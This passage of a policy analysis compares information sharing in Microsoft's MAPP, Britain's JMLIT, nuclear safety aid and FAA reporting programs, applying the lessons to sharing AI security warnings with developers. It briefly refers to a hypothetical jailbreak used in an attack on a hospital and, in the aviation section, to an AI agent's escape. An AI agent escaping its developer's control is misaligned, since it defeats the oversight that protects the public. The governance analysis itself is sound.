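The most important difference is who can fix the problem. Microsoft writes its own patches, so Windows users still got them after the company expelled DPTech, and they could buy protection from other security companies. Only the developer can repair an AI model. MAPP is therefore a good precedent for withholding reports about competitors' models from a developer that leaks information, but not for withholding a warning about the developer's own model.

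### British police and the banks

Banks can see money moving but often don't know which customers the police suspect, while the police know whom they suspect but often can't see those people's transactions. In 2015 the National Crime Agency, which investigates organized crime in Britain, set out to bring this information together through the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT). The agency developed the pilot with the Home Office, the City of London Police, a trade association and a small number of financial institutions, according to its *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025).

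The taskforce shares more information with some banks than with others. A presentation on the website of the British Virgin Islands Financial Services Commission describes the taskforce's early structure. In an operations group, vetted staff from up to 13 banks met investigators in a secure setting to discuss particular suspects. Groups of experts from a larger number of banks studied laundering methods. Every member of the British Bankers' Association received alerts, which contained only non-sensitive intelligence and were meant especially for smaller banks. A 2013 law permitted the exchange, and the participants also signed information sharing agreements. The partnership now has more than 200 members, according to the National Crime Agency.

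In May 2024 the agency started a larger project in which seven banks, including Barclays, NatWest and Lloyds, voluntarily share customer data with it (Ridley and Cruise (2024), in *Seven banks share data with UK law enforcement in 'dirty money' crackdown*). Some of the banks had poor records. NatWest, for example, had pleaded guilty in 2021 to breaking money laundering rules and paid a fine of about £265 million. It had failed to properly monitor the account of a gold dealer that paid very large amounts of cash into its branches.

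NatWest's conviction was, if anything, a reason to include it. The police needed to see the accounts of suspected launderers, and a bank with weak controls is likely to have more such accounts. The developer in the hospital case is similarly useful to the NSA because the criminals have accounts with it.

Cooperation did not protect the banks from punishment. The Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator that prosecuted NatWest, has been a member of the taskforce. In July 2025 it fined Barclays £42 million, partly over a customer that had received large payments from the same gold dealer. Law enforcement had told Barclays that it suspected the dealer of money laundering, but Barclays did not properly reconsider the risk of keeping the customer.

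The published results are modest. By the early 2020s, the National Crime Agency credited the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations and helping to bring about over 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of £86 million. Some of those arrests would have happened anyway. The £86 million is also a tiny fraction of the £100 billion or more that the agency thinks criminals may launder through Britain each year. But the figures leave out whatever the banks prevented by closing accounts and improving their controls.

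Critics worry about what the banks gained in return. Euromoney's *JMLIT* describes a debate about "policy capture", in which banks avoided a new criminal law while the government came to rely more on partnership with them. In 2023 Parliament made it a crime for large companies to fail to prevent fraud, but did not extend the offense to money laundering. This fits the critics' suspicion, though lawmakers had other reasons to be cautious, including the cost to business and the rules that banks already had to follow.

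The comparison with AI developers is weakest on enforcement. The law requires British banks to hold licenses, report suspicious customers and admit inspectors, so an official who shared intelligence with NatWest could leave it to the regulator to punish the bank. In the United States, no regulator has comparable powers over AI developers, so an official who shares information with a careless developer can't be confident that anyone else will discipline it.

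### Nuclear weapons safety

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with other countries and when it refused. The cases include the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. Accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon in any of them could have been a catastrophe for Americans too, so a shared interest in safety can't explain why the United States helped in some cases and not others.

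American officials explained early permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, to the Soviet Union. When China was interested in the technology in the 1990s, the United States declined to share it. Ding attributes the difference to the technology's complexity. The early locks were simple, but engineers built later versions deep into the weapon. To help another country install one, American scientists would have had to work closely with its weapon designers, and each side might have learned how the other's warheads worked.

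Cooperation with Russia in the 1990s went much further. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together for years and came to trust each other enough to discuss difficult technical problems. Sharing depended on such trust but also helped to build it.

Cooperation between China and the United States never got as far. The two countries began working together on science after their political opening in the early 1970s, and nuclear cooperation followed. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China was a latecomer and "eager to learn". Direct exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in the mid-1990s and stopped at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

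The two governments later cooperated on safer subjects, such as guarding nuclear material, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official contact on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still meet, and did so at the center in July 2026. Political rivalry and accusations of theft have each interrupted cooperation, but each time some of it continued in a less sensitive form.

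Pakistan is the closest parallel to an AI developer with a poor conduct record. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States began secretly helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons. The help continued after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted in 2004 that he had passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. US officials told the New York Times that the program had cost almost $100 million by 2007 and had paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training.

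The United States did not give Pakistan permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. American officials feared that sharing them would reveal too much about warhead design and might violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. They also refused to show the Americans where they used much of the equipment that American aid did provide, so the United States could not verify that the money was well spent. In effect, the United States chose to give help that would do little harm if Pakistan misused it.

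Nobody knows how much safer American help made the weapons. No unauthorized nuclear explosion has occurred in the countries that received it or in those that did not. Such explosions are so rare that their absence is weak evidence for any policy.

Ding's distinction is useful for AI. The NSA can describe the jailbreak from the hospital case in a paragraph, as Americans once described the early locks. Teaching a developer to test a model for nerve agent knowledge might take months of joint work, during which its staff could learn a lot that nobody meant to share. An official could reasonably send the jailbreak description to almost any developer and reserve the joint work for those with good records.

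A government has more power over a domestic company than over a foreign government, though. The United States could not inspect Pakistan's weapons or punish its generals, so it could only offer limited help or do nothing. Congress could order an American developer to improve its security, so the government would not have to rely on offers of help alone.

### Aviation safety reports

In aviation, the people who make mistakes report much of the safety information to the government, so aviation provides the best evidence on firewalls, safe harbors, and what the government does with reports.

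The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting program for pilots and others on April 30, 1975, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. NASA, which can't punish pilots, runs the program. A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid the penalty by reporting to NASA within 10 days, if the FAA has found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years and other conditions are met (CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*). A pilot with a recent violation on record loses this protection but can still get the safety information, because NASA removes the names from its reports and puts them in a public database.

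A newer program, the Aviation Safety Action Program, works inside airlines. An employee reports a mistake, and a committee made up of a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector decides what to do about it. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, but the employee must complete any training or other correction the committee requires.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires the committee to exclude reports involving reckless conduct (gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it), violations that employees knew they were committing, apparent crimes, drug or alcohol problems, or deliberate falsehoods. The committee may also exclude a report if the employee has repeated a mistake that it already tried to correct.

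How much of an excluded report investigators may use depends on why it was excluded. If the report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsehood, they may use all of it. If the committee excludes a report because the conduct was reckless, investigators get only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and have to find their own evidence. They may also investigate any violation they learn about from someone else, such as an air traffic controller.

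Rules like those of the FAA's program may suit AI developers less well. The program protects individual employees, who can lose their jobs or licenses. A large company that reports a failure has more to gain from leniency and can hire better lawyers to obtain it.

The FAA's separate program for company disclosures shows the danger. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the planes keep flying for about a week. The airline later paid a $7.5 million penalty. In 2014 the DOT Office of Inspector General still thought the FAA needed to oversee the program better (*Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight*).

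The auditors had found problems with the employee program too. In January 2006 a mechanic died in El Paso, Texas, while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within a day the pilots asked for protection under the program, and the committee agreed. Its FAA member had once flown for the same airline, and he later gave the airline confidential information about a colleague's complaint. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) argues that the committee should not have accepted the pilots' report, because the FAA investigates every accident anyway and would learn little from the report. It also reports that some committees treated the program as an amnesty.

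The people who have to report may find a firewall too weak even when the public finds it too generous. Many pilots considered extra training a punishment, and pilots and airlines disagreed about when an airline could use evidence from outside the report to discipline someone. Pilots at four airlines, including American and Delta, withdrew from the program over such disputes, and Delta's pilots stayed out for about two years.

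### Whether aviation reporting works

The FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) surveyed 94 carriers about four voluntary programs. Sixty-two took part in the Aviation Safety Action Program, and the benefit they mentioned most often was safety data they could not otherwise have obtained. Airlines that stayed out most often said they were too small or lacked resources, and rarely cited distrust of the government. Of the 38 airlines with 15 or fewer planes, 16 belonged to at least one voluntary program, compared with 48 of the 56 larger ones. Small AI developers may likewise not report because they have no staff to do it.

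These are participants' opinions and do not measure safety. In 2015 the FAA adopted a more cooperative approach to enforcement in general, preferring to correct most violations rather than punish them. Five years later, it had not evaluated whether this improved safety, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. FAA officials believed that it did, based on examples.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport through the Aviation Safety Action Program alone. The FAA's automated data showed helicopters and planes coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation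 Safety Board, gave these figures to the Senate (Homendy (2026), in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

The FAA had measurements of how close aircraft were getting but missed the pattern. The airline, PSA, reviewed its own pilots' reports and some shared data from cockpit warning systems, but it had no access to the FAA's measurements. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that limited access to the data, and limited use of it, had made it harder for both government and industry to identify the danger. It recommended that the FAA create a public database of close encounters.

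This is the strongest example in the four fields of harm that occurred because a company lacked information the government had. Nobody had decided to withhold the data as punishment for PSA's conduct. It is uncertain whether the airline would have acted on the data, because the FAA had them and did nothing. But an agency that does not share its findings relies entirely on its own analysts to notice what matters.

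Managers may also block reports. An investigator told the safety board that FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The FAA had promised for decades not to punish pilots for honest reports, but its own air traffic staff were still afraid. An AI developer could have the same problem if engineers need approval from a vice president who is trying to launch a product before they can report an agent's escape.

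Reporting is probably easier in aviation than in AI, partly because pilots usually share the danger with their passengers, while an AI developer's staff are seldom among the people whom an attack on a hospital would hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting systems may work better when the people reporting share an interest in preventing the risk, or when the systems are combined with safe harbors or other incentives. It recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

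Aviation also separates the airlines, the regulator and the accident investigators. Without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). An independent board could therefore tell the Senate that the FAA had missed the danger near Washington. No comparable body would investigate an agency that had withheld a warning about an AI model.

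### How the four compare

| Field | Conduct or concern | Response | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's program | DPTech leaked in 2012; a suspected leak in 2025 | Expelled DPTech; later gave members in some countries only general descriptions | DPTech's leak did limited known damage; effect of the 2025 limits unknown |
| British banks | Some broke money laundering rules | Kept sharing, while a regulator imposed fines | Arrests and seizures, with no comparison group |
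| Nuclear safety | Rivalry, alleged theft, Khan's sales | Shared simple or low-risk help, withheld complex locks | No unauthorized explosion, which proves little |
| Aviation reports | Errors, violations and sometimes recklessness | Protected honest reports, excluded reckless and deliberate conduct | Airlines value the data; FAA had not evaluated its wider policy by 2020 |

The people who shared information usually responded to distrust by changing what they shared. Microsoft replaced exploit code with descriptions, and the United States sent Pakistan goggles and helicopters but no locks. JMLIT gave most banks only its less sensitive alerts, although because of their size and role rather than their conduct. Complete exclusion was less common. In the clearest case, Microsoft excluded DPTech after identifying it as the leaker.

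In banking and aviation, punishment also continued alongside cooperation. NatWest and Barclays paid fines while they worked with the police, and the FAA can still pursue violations it discovers itself. The Environmental Protection Agency likewise kept dealing with Volkswagen after accusing it. These examples count against the idea that a government must choose between helping a company and holding it responsible, though they all come from fields with strong regulators.

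The value of excluding a partner with a poor record depended on whether it could be replaced. Microsoft could do without DPTech, but the police could not easily do without a large bank, and only Pakistan could guard its own weapons. An AI developer is replaceable when the information concerns other companies' models but not when it concerns its own, so neither kind of precedent covers every case.

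Aviation is the only field with a long history of protecting honest reports. That protection suits individuals who make mistakes and share the danger, but it worked less well for Southwest, a company with money at stake. A paragraph describing a flaw in general terms can help a security company, but a general description isn't enough for a country that wants to install a modern lock on a warhead.

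None of the four cases was a controlled test of sharing against withholding. Nobody chose at random which banks would receive intelligence or which countries would receive nuclear help, and the recipients differed in many other ways. DPTech's expulsion coincided with tighter controls on everyone else, so a long period without leaks would not have shown which measure had worked. People outside an agency also hear more about leaks and arrests than about warnings that someone withheld without visible harm.

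An agency could run a better test with information that would do little damage whether shared or withheld. It could send routine security advice to a randomly chosen half of small developers, scan the public-facing systems of both halves a month later, and then send the advice to the rest. If it had rated the developers' records beforehand, it could also see whether those with poor records were less likely to act on the advice. The test could not measure leaks of classified intelligence or how withholding information affects companies' future conduct, and no agency should try it with a warning about an attack on a hospital.
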